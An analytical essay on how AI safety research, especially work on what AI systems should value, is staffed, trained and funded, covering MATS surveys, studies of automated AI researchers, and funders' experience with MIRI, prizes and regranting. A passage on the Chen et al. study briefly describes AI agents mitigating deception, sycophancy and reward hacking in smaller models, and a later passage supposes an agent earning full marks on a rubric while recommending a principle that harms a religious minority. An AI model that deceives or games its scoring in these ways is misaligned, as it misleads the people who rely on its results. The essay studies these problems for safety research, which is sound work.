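Much safety research happens outside dedicated organisations. In one dataset of published papers, only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. A researcher who commented on the field growth analysis similarly said that it counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses academics who do the same work without the label. This undercount would affect every subject, but perhaps value specification more than most, since philosophers and social scientists have less reason to adopt the label.

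Funders interested in AI welfare or cooperation also pay for some relevant work. Macroscopic supports both causes, and Arb Research names it as a funder of the social contract agenda. Longview runs a fund for digital minds, a topic that bears on whose interests count. The Cooperative AI Foundation helps pay for pluralistic alignment. Only part of this money counts as funding for value specification, because a grant to study how AI systems bargain with each other, for example, might not cover any work on what goals they should bargain for.

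Arb Research doesn't add up public funding, so any total for value specification is a guess. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, 15–30 people cost $3–6 million a year. That is 1–2% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, and far less than the roughly $35 million a year it now gives Redwood Research.

### Why is the number small?

There are three likely explanations for such a small number: few people apply to do this work, funders reject many of those who do, or the work has low expected returns. If the returns are low, funders and researchers are right to put their effort elsewhere.

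Application records could show whether value specification gets few grants because few people apply or because funders reject the proposals. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects and two are on value specification. If only four such projects applied, the funder accepted half of them and isn't the main obstacle. If 100 applied, it accepted 2%, which is unusually low for a funder that normally accepts 10% of proposals. A public list of grants would look the same in both cases because it leaves out rejected proposals.

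Even a high rejection rate wouldn't show that the funder was wrong, because the proposals might have been weak. To find out, someone would need the reviewers' scores and reasons, and would have to check several years later what the projects just above and below the cut-off had achieved. If specialists then judged that the value specification projects had achieved less than other projects with similar scores, low returns would be the better explanation for the rejections. But specialists may disagree about what a value specification project achieved, so this test will be weaker for value specification than for lie detection.

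Application counts can also be misleading, because researchers who expect rejection may not apply. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call discouraged proposals on conceptual topics. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so a philosopher may be missing from its portfolio because nobody approached them. A funder could test for both problems by setting aside money for value specification and advertising it widely. If strong proposals arrived, the earlier lack of applications would have had more to do with expectations than with a lack of capable people.

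The existing evidence points in different directions:

- Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", but its announcement doesn't divide them by subject.
- The UK AI Security Institute's totals for applications and awards would be very informative if split by subject.
- MATS does publish figures by track, and its similar offer rates for theory and empirical applicants don't suggest that it rejects theorists unusually often. Its theory track covers much more than values, however.
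- Open Philanthropy's reasons for discouraging conceptual proposals suggest plenty of applicants and low expected returns, at least in the view of a funder that doubts its own ability to judge them.
- The weak response to Wei Dai's list of philosophical problems suggests few applicants, partly because researchers themselves expect low returns.

The last two points suggest that expected returns matter a lot, so it's worth asking how low they would have to be. Suppose the value of a subject's research grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it:

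value = w × ln(n)

Here n is the number of people and w is the subject's importance and tractability combined. One more person adds about w / n, so each newcomer adds less than the one before. With 30 people in value specification and 150 in reverse engineering, a newcomer would add the same amount in either if w were five times as large for reverse engineering. A newcomer should therefore prefer reverse engineering only if doubling its workforce would be worth more than five times as much as doubling that of value specification.

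Some people will find that plausible, and others will think it far too pessimistic about value specification. Nobody has measured either side of the comparison. The formula may also fail for very small fields. If researchers need colleagues to criticise their drafts, the 31st person could add more than the 30th, and a funder that supported one philosopher at a time would never discover this.

Coefficient Giving's public records list 226 AI-related grants for 2025. One person could probably sort them by subject in a few days, which would give better data on awards. Only the funder could sort the proposals it rejected, but it could publish the number of applications and awards in each subject without naming any applicant.

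## Does training on measurable projects prepare researchers for the hard parts?

The shortage of people in value specification would matter less if researchers who trained on measurable projects later moved into it. Supporters of measurable work often expect something like this. Their argument has three steps:

1. Frequent feedback turns newcomers into better researchers.
2. Their skill carries over to questions that have no metric.
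3. Enough of them later take up those questions.

The steps can fail separately. The researcher on the probe project might become an excellent experimenter without learning how to compare moral principles, or might learn to do both and still work on probes for a whole career.

### Does frequent feedback build skill?

Someone who makes dozens of attempts in six months will probably learn more than someone who completes a sixth of one long project. Some beginners in interpretability get feedback even faster. After up to a month on the basics, they do projects of one to five days each, then sprints of one or two weeks, and continue only the ones that go best. A ten-week program would have room for ten small projects of five working days each.

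Most of the evidence on what trainees gain comes from MATS alumni. A 2024 survey had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%, so about 85 alumni didn't answer. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 responses. They gave these explanations of how the program had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
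| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

In its commentary, MATS concludes that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list", and that alumni named skill less often than networks and credentials. The table doesn't clearly show this, because skill is the most common single answer, with 32 mentions. Résumés, connections and references have 75 mentions together, but that compares three answers about credentials and contacts with one about skill.

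The answer about skills is also too broad to test the training argument. An alumnus who learned to write code faster would give the same answer as one who learned to choose better questions, and only the second skill is likely to help much with value specification.

Both surveys were voluntary and had no control group. MATS warns that the 2025 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, so their answers are best treated as an upper bound on its impact. Each answer is also a respondent's guess about what would have happened without the program.

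MATS could get a rough comparison group from its own records. In a few years, it could survey the 63 applicants from summer 2026 whom mentors ranked but who got no offer, and compare their work with that of the fellows. Mentors generally ranked the fellows higher, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be much better than asking alumni to guess how their careers would have gone without MATS.

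Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, says in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around the start of 2026, that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average than those with less. This fits the first step, although people who were good at research from the start are also more likely to have stayed in it long enough to gain experience. The first step is plausible, but the surveys add little to common sense.

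### Does the skill carry over?

In *My research process*, Neel Nanda gives a good reason to start with experiments. Nanda describes part of research taste as an intuition that a researcher feels as excitement, boredom or scepticism about a direction. It develops slowly, through repeated exposure and feedback. Nanda compares building this intuition to gathering data to train a neural network.

The comparison makes a strong case for apprenticeship on measurable projects. Someone who finishes 30 small projects has 30 chances to discover that an exciting idea was a dead end or that a dull anomaly was important, while someone who starts with the value-conflict project gets perhaps one result after three years. Nanda reports that recommendations based on this intuition are right fairly often, and regards experienced researchers as often excellent at it, though not flawless. On this view, a newcomer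 who goes straight to the hardest questions has no such intuition to guide their choices.

However, the same comparison suggests a serious objection. A network that does well on one kind of data can do badly on another, as the detectors tested by Cooney and colleagues did when they moved from prompted lies to trained concealment. Researchers who develop their intuition through experiments learn which experiments work. The value-conflict project may then bore them or seem like a dead end, because it has no baseline, quick test or other feature that came before success in the past. They would experience this reaction as good taste and have no obvious reason to doubt it, whereas a complete beginner would at least not have learned to find the question unpromising.

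One of the rules in *Two rules for good research taste* illustrates how such a habit could form. The rule is to build on technology that clearly works, unless strong empirical results or a good intuition favour a new approach. This is sensible in machine learning, where people can usually check what works, but no method of value specification has been clearly shown to work. Training models on human feedback comes closest, so a researcher who followed the rule too strictly might never look beyond it.

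Nobody seems to have tested whether early habits have this effect. A study could give trainees the same conceptual and experimental proposals before and after a fellowship, and ask which they would pursue and why. If they became better at spotting flaws in both kinds but less willing to pursue the conceptual ones, both Nanda's defence and the objection would be partly right.

Some habits from experimental work probably carry over, such as looking for results that would prove an idea wrong and dropping the idea if they appear. Kantamneni and Engels did this in their work on sparse autoencoders. A researcher on the value-conflict project needs to be just as willing to look for cases that defeat a favoured principle. Skill at choosing questions is less likely to carry over. Nanda's account of taste includes deep knowledge of a field and its underlying principles, and deep knowledge of neural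 networks doesn't replace having thought about religious toleration.

Trainees can also develop taste without running many experiments. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2016 list of concrete problems, points out that it often takes several months to test an idea properly. He suggests some cheaper sources of feedback:

- asking a mentor to judge the idea;
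- watching what happens when other people try it, and comparing the results with one's expectations;
- interviewing researchers about how they choose problems.

Somebody who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so the second exercise can give them a lot of feedback on ideas they don't test themselves. It works less well for value specification, because few people will try the idea and their results may be unclear. The other two exercises could work quite well, but they need a mentor who knows the subject. A trainee who relies on a mentor's verdict will also pick up the mentor's mistakes, whereas one who runs experiments can eventually discover them.

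### Do trained researchers move to harder questions?

No study seems to have tracked whether trainees go on to work on value specification. MATS's 2025 survey covers alumni's employers, publications and funding, but not whether they changed research topics. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes a survey and interviews with 18 fellows about five months after their program. That is long enough to find out who got a job, but a move from experiments to moral questions could take much longer.

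When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked whether MATS could help someone become a Connector, Kidd said it had probably helped dozens. His examples included Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Paul Riechers of Simplex, two research organisations, and to some extent Marius Hobbhahn, who works on tests for deception. These examples suggest that people can go through a mostly experimental program and then develop new agendas. But these are technical agendas about how AI systems work or how to test them, and none is mainly about what an AI system should value.

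Kidd also said that new agendas usually come from Connectors, and that most of the prominent ones he could think of had spent a long time on research doctorates in the sciences. Others, such as Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, had no doctorate but had spent years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for theoretical work. The doctorates support the second step of the training argument, since the people who earned them brought skills from one science to a new field. They also suggest that the training takes years rather than the ten weeks of a fellowship.

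The other group fits the training argument less well. Shlegeris went on to help develop AI control, which is now largely experimental, so he moved roughly from theory to experiments. Gabriel, Carlsmith and Shevlin didn't make the expected move either, since none of them came to their laboratories from experiments on models.

MATS doesn't particularly encourage strong experimenters to move on to harder questions. Kidd said it would be "strictly counterproductive" on the margin for a very strong Iterator to stop and try to invent a new paradigm, because the field's main research bets need more people and will produce demonstrable results. He still wants a varied portfolio, and expects most new ideas to come from senior researchers or experts in other fields. This may be a good way to divide the work, but supporters of the training argument can't promise that people will move on to harder questions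 later if the best trainees are advised to stay where they are. Wentworth's selection model gives another reason for doubt, since in it the people who keep their funding are mostly those who have found measurable work that suits them.

Even so, a few alumni moving into value specification would make a big difference to such a small subject. MATS had 446 alumni when Kidd gave the interview. If 2% of them moved, that would be about nine people, in a subject that employs roughly 15–30. A survey could miss them. If none of 123 randomly chosen alumni had moved, the true share could still be as high as about 2.4%, or 11 people.

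This calculation gives the training argument only limited support. A dedicated program that trained 20 people in value specification and kept half of them in the subject would add ten researchers, slightly more than the nine or so that the 446 alumni would add at a rate of 2%. The alumni do other useful work, so this isn't a reason to close MATS. But it suggests that training people on experiments and waiting for some to change subjects is an inefficient way to supply researchers for value specification, unless the experimental training makes them far better at it.

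### AI agents and measurable alignment problems

The training argument assumes that newcomers will run the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), AI agents did much of this work themselves. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten alignment failures in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, the process went like this:

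1. Four agents reviewed the existing literature.
2. Five others worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
3. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. It rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.
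4. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a method raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, it closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

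According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. They also acknowledge that the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, which exaggerates how good the method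 was.

In a further test that bears more directly on training, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so experienced people's suggestions about what to try first made no visible difference, even though the agents could now revise them.

The agents still benefited from human research, since each of these runs began with a literature review. When Chen and colleagues removed the review in a test on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once. People had also already decided what counted as a failure and built benchmarks for it. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to improve where no benchmark exists.

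Some of these definitions settle questions about values in advance. In the study, a model shows social bias when it lets a person's demographic group drive the content it generates. This rule is reasonable for most requests, but a parent who asks for a reading list suited to a Muslim family wants the group to matter. The agents were good at making a model follow the rule, but finding its proper exceptions would be value specification.

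The agents' work is very similar to the probe project. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A newcomer whose main skill is running experiments like these now has strong competition.

### Where the agents' judgement failed

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions without a fixed score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model receives data unlike what it was built for. Agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected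 both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed problems with their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the ones the original authors had started with.

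The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend 36–48 hours exploring three methods but committed to one after five hours. Both agents tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the tests failed, and settled for narrow negative results. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day, although both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

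More feedback didn't solve this. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They lacked a sense of which criticism mattered, when a test was too weak to rule out an idea, and when to start again, which are a large part of research taste.

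Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core research team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they interpreted the results. The team's collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or settled on an idea too early. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. The team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5, which may do better.

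The two studies used the same model, so its raw ability can't explain why the agents did so much better in one than in the other. The setups differed in several ways, but a clear score is a likely reason. Chen's agents could see from a leaderboard that a method was poor, while Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress.

### What should newcomers practise now?

These results probably lower the value of routine experimental skill and raise the value of taste. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that AI was lowering the minimum technical skill researchers need, and that people would still have to check AI output where mistakes are serious. The employers who expect Connectors to become more valuable made a similar prediction.

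Newcomers may still need to run experiments to develop research taste. If Nanda is right about intuition, someone who only reads the agents' final report misses most of the feedback. Trainees used to get this feedback during their apprenticeship while doing useful work. Once an agent can do that work for a few dollars, a mentor has less reason to give it to a beginner, and the beginner may never learn enough to supervise the agent.

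Automation could also make taste quicker to learn. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $960, excluding graphics processors. Before looking at the leaderboard, a trainee could write down which of the agents' methods will work and why, then compare the predictions with the results. With roughly 150 methods in a run, the trainee would get far more feedback in two days than in the several months Olah allows for properly testing one idea.

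That kind of judgement may not stay scarce for long. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. *Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers have already made progress measurable in many areas of alignment, including control and the oversight of stronger systems. For other areas, it proposes writing a detailed rubric, letting automated researchers optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. If this works, automated researchers could eventually take over much conceptual research too.

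Bowkis and colleagues explain that even if no agent sabotages the research and the program appears to find a solution, its results could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A rubric for the value-conflict project might reward fair summaries of opposing views and difficult test cases. An agent could score well on both and still recommend a principle that treats a religious minority badly. Somebody would have to notice this and persuade others that the principle was flawed, even though the essay had earned full marks.

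An agent could also produce 20 objections to a principle in a minute, giving the researcher on the value-conflict project much faster feedback. But the researcher would still have to decide which objections were fatal, and Kirgis's agents were poor at that kind of decision. Practice on probes might improve a researcher's judgment a little. Arguing through many hard cases with a good moral philosopher would probably improve it more, but few training programs offer that.

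## What happened when funders paid for conceptual research that was hard to evaluate?

Funders have occasionally paid for conceptual research that they found hard to judge. Their experience gives some idea of how a project like the value-conflict study might fare. Useful points of comparison are who judged the work, what evidence they had, what the money produced, and what the funder concluded.

The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy's funding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to agent foundations in 2013. This case concerns funding for theory rather than value specification, but both are hard for a funder to judge for many of the same reasons.

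### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy found the research especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged a review of five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another new researcher would contribute.

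Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but not in the time available. Nate Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) gives the example of a distant digit of π. The digit has only one possible value, but someone who can't compute it should think a 3 is as likely as a 5. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it treats a reasoner as knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought people would need a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty to understand how a very capable AI system thinks.

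The funder had eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assess whether the results were new, difficult and well argued. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, also assessed whether the work would reduce risks from AI. Amodei and Olah co-wrote the 2016 list of concrete problems, which favoured questions that were ready for experiments. A program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

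Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy, summarizing its advisers' impression, compared the combined output to one to three years of work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

One paper did much better, though its reviews show that a paper's technical quality and its relevance can be judged very differently. It presented a tool for software that checks a proof about its replacement before installing it, and whose replacement can do the same for the next version. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project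 immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs. Another thought it about as promising as other safety proposals. Both advisers said they weren't well qualified to judge the technical side, so the funder had to combine one person's opinion of the logic with other people's opinions of its usefulness.

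Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and gave $500,000. It thought a case could be made for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would signal its mixed opinion. Several of its reasons had little to do with the five results:

- It was unsure of its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic.
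- It wanted more researchers in the field, and a wider range of approaches.
- It credited MIRI with explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention.

Christiano's optimism could mean that the work looks better to people who understand it, but people also spend longer on subjects they already find promising. The third reason is in effect a reward for conceptual work that the funder could recognise as valuable only years later, which is too late for a new researcher who needs an income.

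### How much could the reviews reveal?

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, a lukewarm review was weak evidence about how much progress MIRI had made.

Some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose the funder starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. Reviewers will be unimpressed 70% of the time if it has, and 90% of the time if it hasn't. After an unimpressed review, the chance of progress is

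0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

The review lowers the estimate by only six points. An enthusiastic review would raise it to 75%, because a reviewer is three times as likely to be enthusiastic if MIRI has made progress. A funder in this position therefore learns much more from an enthusiastic review than from an indifferent one.

MIRI gave two reasons why reviewers might miss good work. One came from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the most useful ideas would have simple cores. He expected a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years to think anyone could have found them. He regarded MIRI's complicated proofs as a sign that its researchers were still confused. If he was right, how hard a result was to obtain is a poor measure of its value.

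The other reason was that two of the papers were more interesting together than apart, which reviewers who read only one of them couldn't have seen. One gave a method for assigning probabilities that respects logical relationships, so that claims known to exclude each other never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns, as in the case of π. Soares explained that the simple versions of these methods were incompatible, and that attempts to combine them led to a more general result called logical induction.

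MIRI's predictions weren't perfect, though. Soares gave the paper on self-checking software only a 10% chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers, the second-lowest among the four papers he made forecasts for, but it impressed them most. This is only one case, but it suggests that reviewers could recognise some good work without years of background, which makes their indifference to the rest slightly more informative.

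Soares traced the disagreement over relevance to two questions that reviewers couldn't settle by checking the papers' proofs. He thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought that basic research had a better chance of influencing which kind of advanced AI people build first.

### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

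Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI after two years. Instead, it made a much larger grant in October 2017. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the grant largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy hadn't previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

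| Grant to MIRI | Amount | What the funder said decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Its own review, together with MIRI's wider influence |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Mainly one enthusiastic review; less concern about signalling too much support |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | The combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The combined judgements of the same committee |

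The calculation above justifies giving one review so much weight only if the funder didn't have to ask many people to get it. If ten people read an unremarkable result and each has a 10% chance of being excited by it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be. Requiring the reviewer to have an outstanding reputation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers stayed sceptical, and the funder became more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

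In 2017, the program officer who led the funder's technical safety work put the chance that this kind of theory would significantly help at about 10%, allowing for the other research that people would probably do. He didn't think MIRI's unusual style was the main reason AI researchers were sceptical, because most of the reviews were thoughtful and accurate. But he was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and he did think its style was the main reason few professional philosophers had taken it up. A funder who judged this work by how many philosophers supported it would have missed what he considered good work.

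He also reported that the technical advisers had consistently found value specification more promising than MIRI's agent foundations research. He mainly meant computer scientists' work on how AI systems could learn or represent values, which leaves out much of what the value-conflict project would study. Still, the advisers' doubts about MIRI's theory clearly didn't extend to every question about values.

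The later grants depended much less on visible evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* refers readers to its earlier discussions for the arguments and leaves the amount to the committee. Open Philanthropy used almost the same wording in 2020, and neither explanation includes a new assessment of the research. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the previous one together provided $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. That was nearly nine times the annual amount of the 2016 grant.

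Committee members may have known more about MIRI than the public did. Using a committee to average several people's judgements can also be sensible, based on the earlier calculation on multiple reviewers. But outsiders can't learn much from the committee's success or failure, because they can't tell whether its members were judging MIRI's research, its people or its general usefulness to the field.

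### MIRI's verdict on its own work

In 2017, MIRI shifted most of its effort to a new, more engineering-heavy program. MIRI wanted new foundations for AI that didn't depend on the usual way of training neural networks. It kept most of its research private by default, so outside reviewers had less to judge just as its grants grew larger.

In December 2019, MIRI described steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, eight months after MIRI announced the largest grant, its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the program had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of how MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Speed was part of the reason for stopping, because he thought the field was working to a deadline.

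The people who did this research attribute the failure to the work itself rather than to those who judged it. MIRI's leaders gave up the research they had been most excited about even though the funder had just increased its support, which is some evidence that researchers can recognise failure without a metric. However, they took more than three years to decide, and nobody outside MIRI can check whether they should have stopped sooner or kept going.

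The new program's failure does not count against the work that reviewers read in 2016, which was part of MIRI's agent foundations research. MIRI continued that research alongside the new program. One of the five results from 2016 was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy that had received very mixed reviews. A logic journal appears to have published a revised version in 2020. MIRI's public output that year included a new mathematical model of agency and Abram Demski's agenda on normativity, which comes much closer to value specification.

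By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI had prioritized policy and communications over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and it had been surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers were taking the danger. It thought most of the field was working on questions unrelated to the central difficulties, and it didn't conclude that experimental research was a better choice than theory. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and should do more empirical work.

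The grants may have been worth more for the people they supported than for the research they paid for. Open Philanthropy had given this as a reason for funding in 2016. Evan Hubinger, for example, was mentoring new researchers at MIRI in 2020 and later helped fund a research organisation that did very well. But nobody knows what he would have done without MIRI, and an example chosen because it turned out well can't show how often grants have this effect.

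### Prizes and an incubator

A funder that pays only for finished ideas doesn't have to predict which researchers will succeed. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, tried this in early 2022 with a contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Entrants proposed training methods, and the organisers looked for situations in which each would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the organisers, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered.

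The contest's judges knew the subject extremely well and had an unusually clear way to judge proposals, because one good counterexample was enough to reject one. The main thing the contest lacked was new ideas. Entrants also bore the risk of working without pay, and 141 proposals earned nothing. That is tolerable for a few days' work, but few people could afford to spend three years on the value-conflict project for a chance at a prize. Judges of a contest on that subject might also disagree about whether a counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. If a principle required religious parents to accept a secular curriculum, for example, some judges would consider this an obvious failure and others the right answer.

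The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–23 also offered prizes for conceptual work, on two more technical questions that did not concern what an AI system should value. One was why a trained model may pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and the other was how to design a capable AI system that lets people shut it down.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, paid for people's time instead. Its Refine program brought together five people for about three months in 2022 to develop new conceptual research agendas. Adam Shimi ran the program, having earlier organised the experiment with reviews of forum posts. Refine never had a second cohort, but that alone is weak evidence about the quality of the participants' ideas. People can develop an agenda in three months, but they usually need longer to find out whether it was worth developing.

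### Regranting and Timaeus

Manifund, an open grants platform, lets people who already know the field choose which projects to fund. It gives each of these "regrantors" a budget, typically starting at around $100,000. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they have contacts and specialised knowledge that the professional lacks. This is an attempt to raise r, the correlation between a funder's judgement and a project's true value.

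Manifund's leading example is Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. In August 2023, Hubinger, Ryan Kidd of MATS and two other people gave it its first $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that its stake would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, which is more than the total of $5.2 million it has spent on regranting.

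Manifund acknowledges that it is looking at a few successes, and it was raising money when it published them. If a program makes 100 grants and each has a 3% chance of a spectacular result through luck alone, there is a 95% chance of at least one. Manifund's argument still has some force, because it compares the gain from one grant with the cost of the whole program, including the failures, and a funder who makes risky bets can reasonably rely on rare large wins.

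The more serious problem is that Manifund's $7.6 million figure reflects how much another funder later chose to give, rather than anything Timaeus discovered. Coefficient Giving could be wrong about Resolution, in which case Manifund would have correctly predicted a mistaken funding decision. The $160 million also went to a larger organisation with a different leader, so it's unclear how much of it reflects confidence in Timaeus.

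A much smaller grant is more relevant to value specification. In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker gave Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness and moral patienthood instead of applying for jobs. Becker considered Long one of the world's leading experts on AI consciousness and was astonished that Long was unsure whether to ask for support. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Claude Opus 4 in what Manifund describes as the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a frontier model.

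Becker relied mostly on what he knew about Long, and a mistake would have cost little because the grant covered only five weeks. Like Shevlin's work on machine minds, the research he funded covers only part of value specification. Long also had ideas for experiments that were nearly ready to start, so Becker's success doesn't show that a regrantor would support someone who had only an argument.

Several of Manifund's other successes are easy for outsiders to recognise, including a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, a widely used set of interpretability tools and an organisation that tests models for scheming. This may reflect what regrantors choose to fund, but it could also reflect what persuades donors. If a regrantor had funded an excellent essay on moral disagreement, Manifund would have had trouble presenting it as a success.

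### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also delegates, but it combines the views of several evaluators. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do at each organisation. Software then simulates the evaluators taking turns to spend. On each turn, an evaluator gives the next portion to the organisation where they think it would do the most good, taking into account what the others have already given. The donors decide how much money each evaluator can allocate.

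Suppose three evaluators each have $100,000 to spend in portions of $50,000. All three value successive portions for the probe project at 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points. Anna and Ben see no value in the value-conflict project, but Chloe, who has studied moral philosophy, values its first portion at 10 points and its second at 9.

| Turn | Evaluator | Best remaining options | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
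| 1 | Anna | Probe 9, value conflict 0 | Probe |
| 2 | Ben | Probe 8, value conflict 0 | Probe |
| 3 | Chloe | Probe 7, value conflict 10 | Value conflict |
| 4 | Anna | Probe 7, value conflict 0 | Probe |
| 5 | Ben | Probe 6, value conflict 0 | Probe |
| 6 | Chloe | Probe 5, value conflict 9 | Value conflict |

The probe project gets $200,000 and the value-conflict project gets $100,000. If the fund had averaged the three opinions first, the value-conflict project would have started at only 3.3 points (10 divided by 3). Even the sixth portion for the probe project is worth 4 points, so the probe project would have received all the money.

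A project can therefore succeed with one enthusiastic supporter, which is an advantage for work that few people can judge. The earlier calculation favoured averaging the scores of multiple reviewers, but it was for reviewers who were all equally accurate. If Anna and Ben know nothing about moral philosophy, their zeros mostly add noise. However, the process works just as well for an enthusiast who is wrong. Chloe's score has the same effect whether she has noticed something the others missed or simply likes the subject, so the result depends on how well the donors choose their evaluators.

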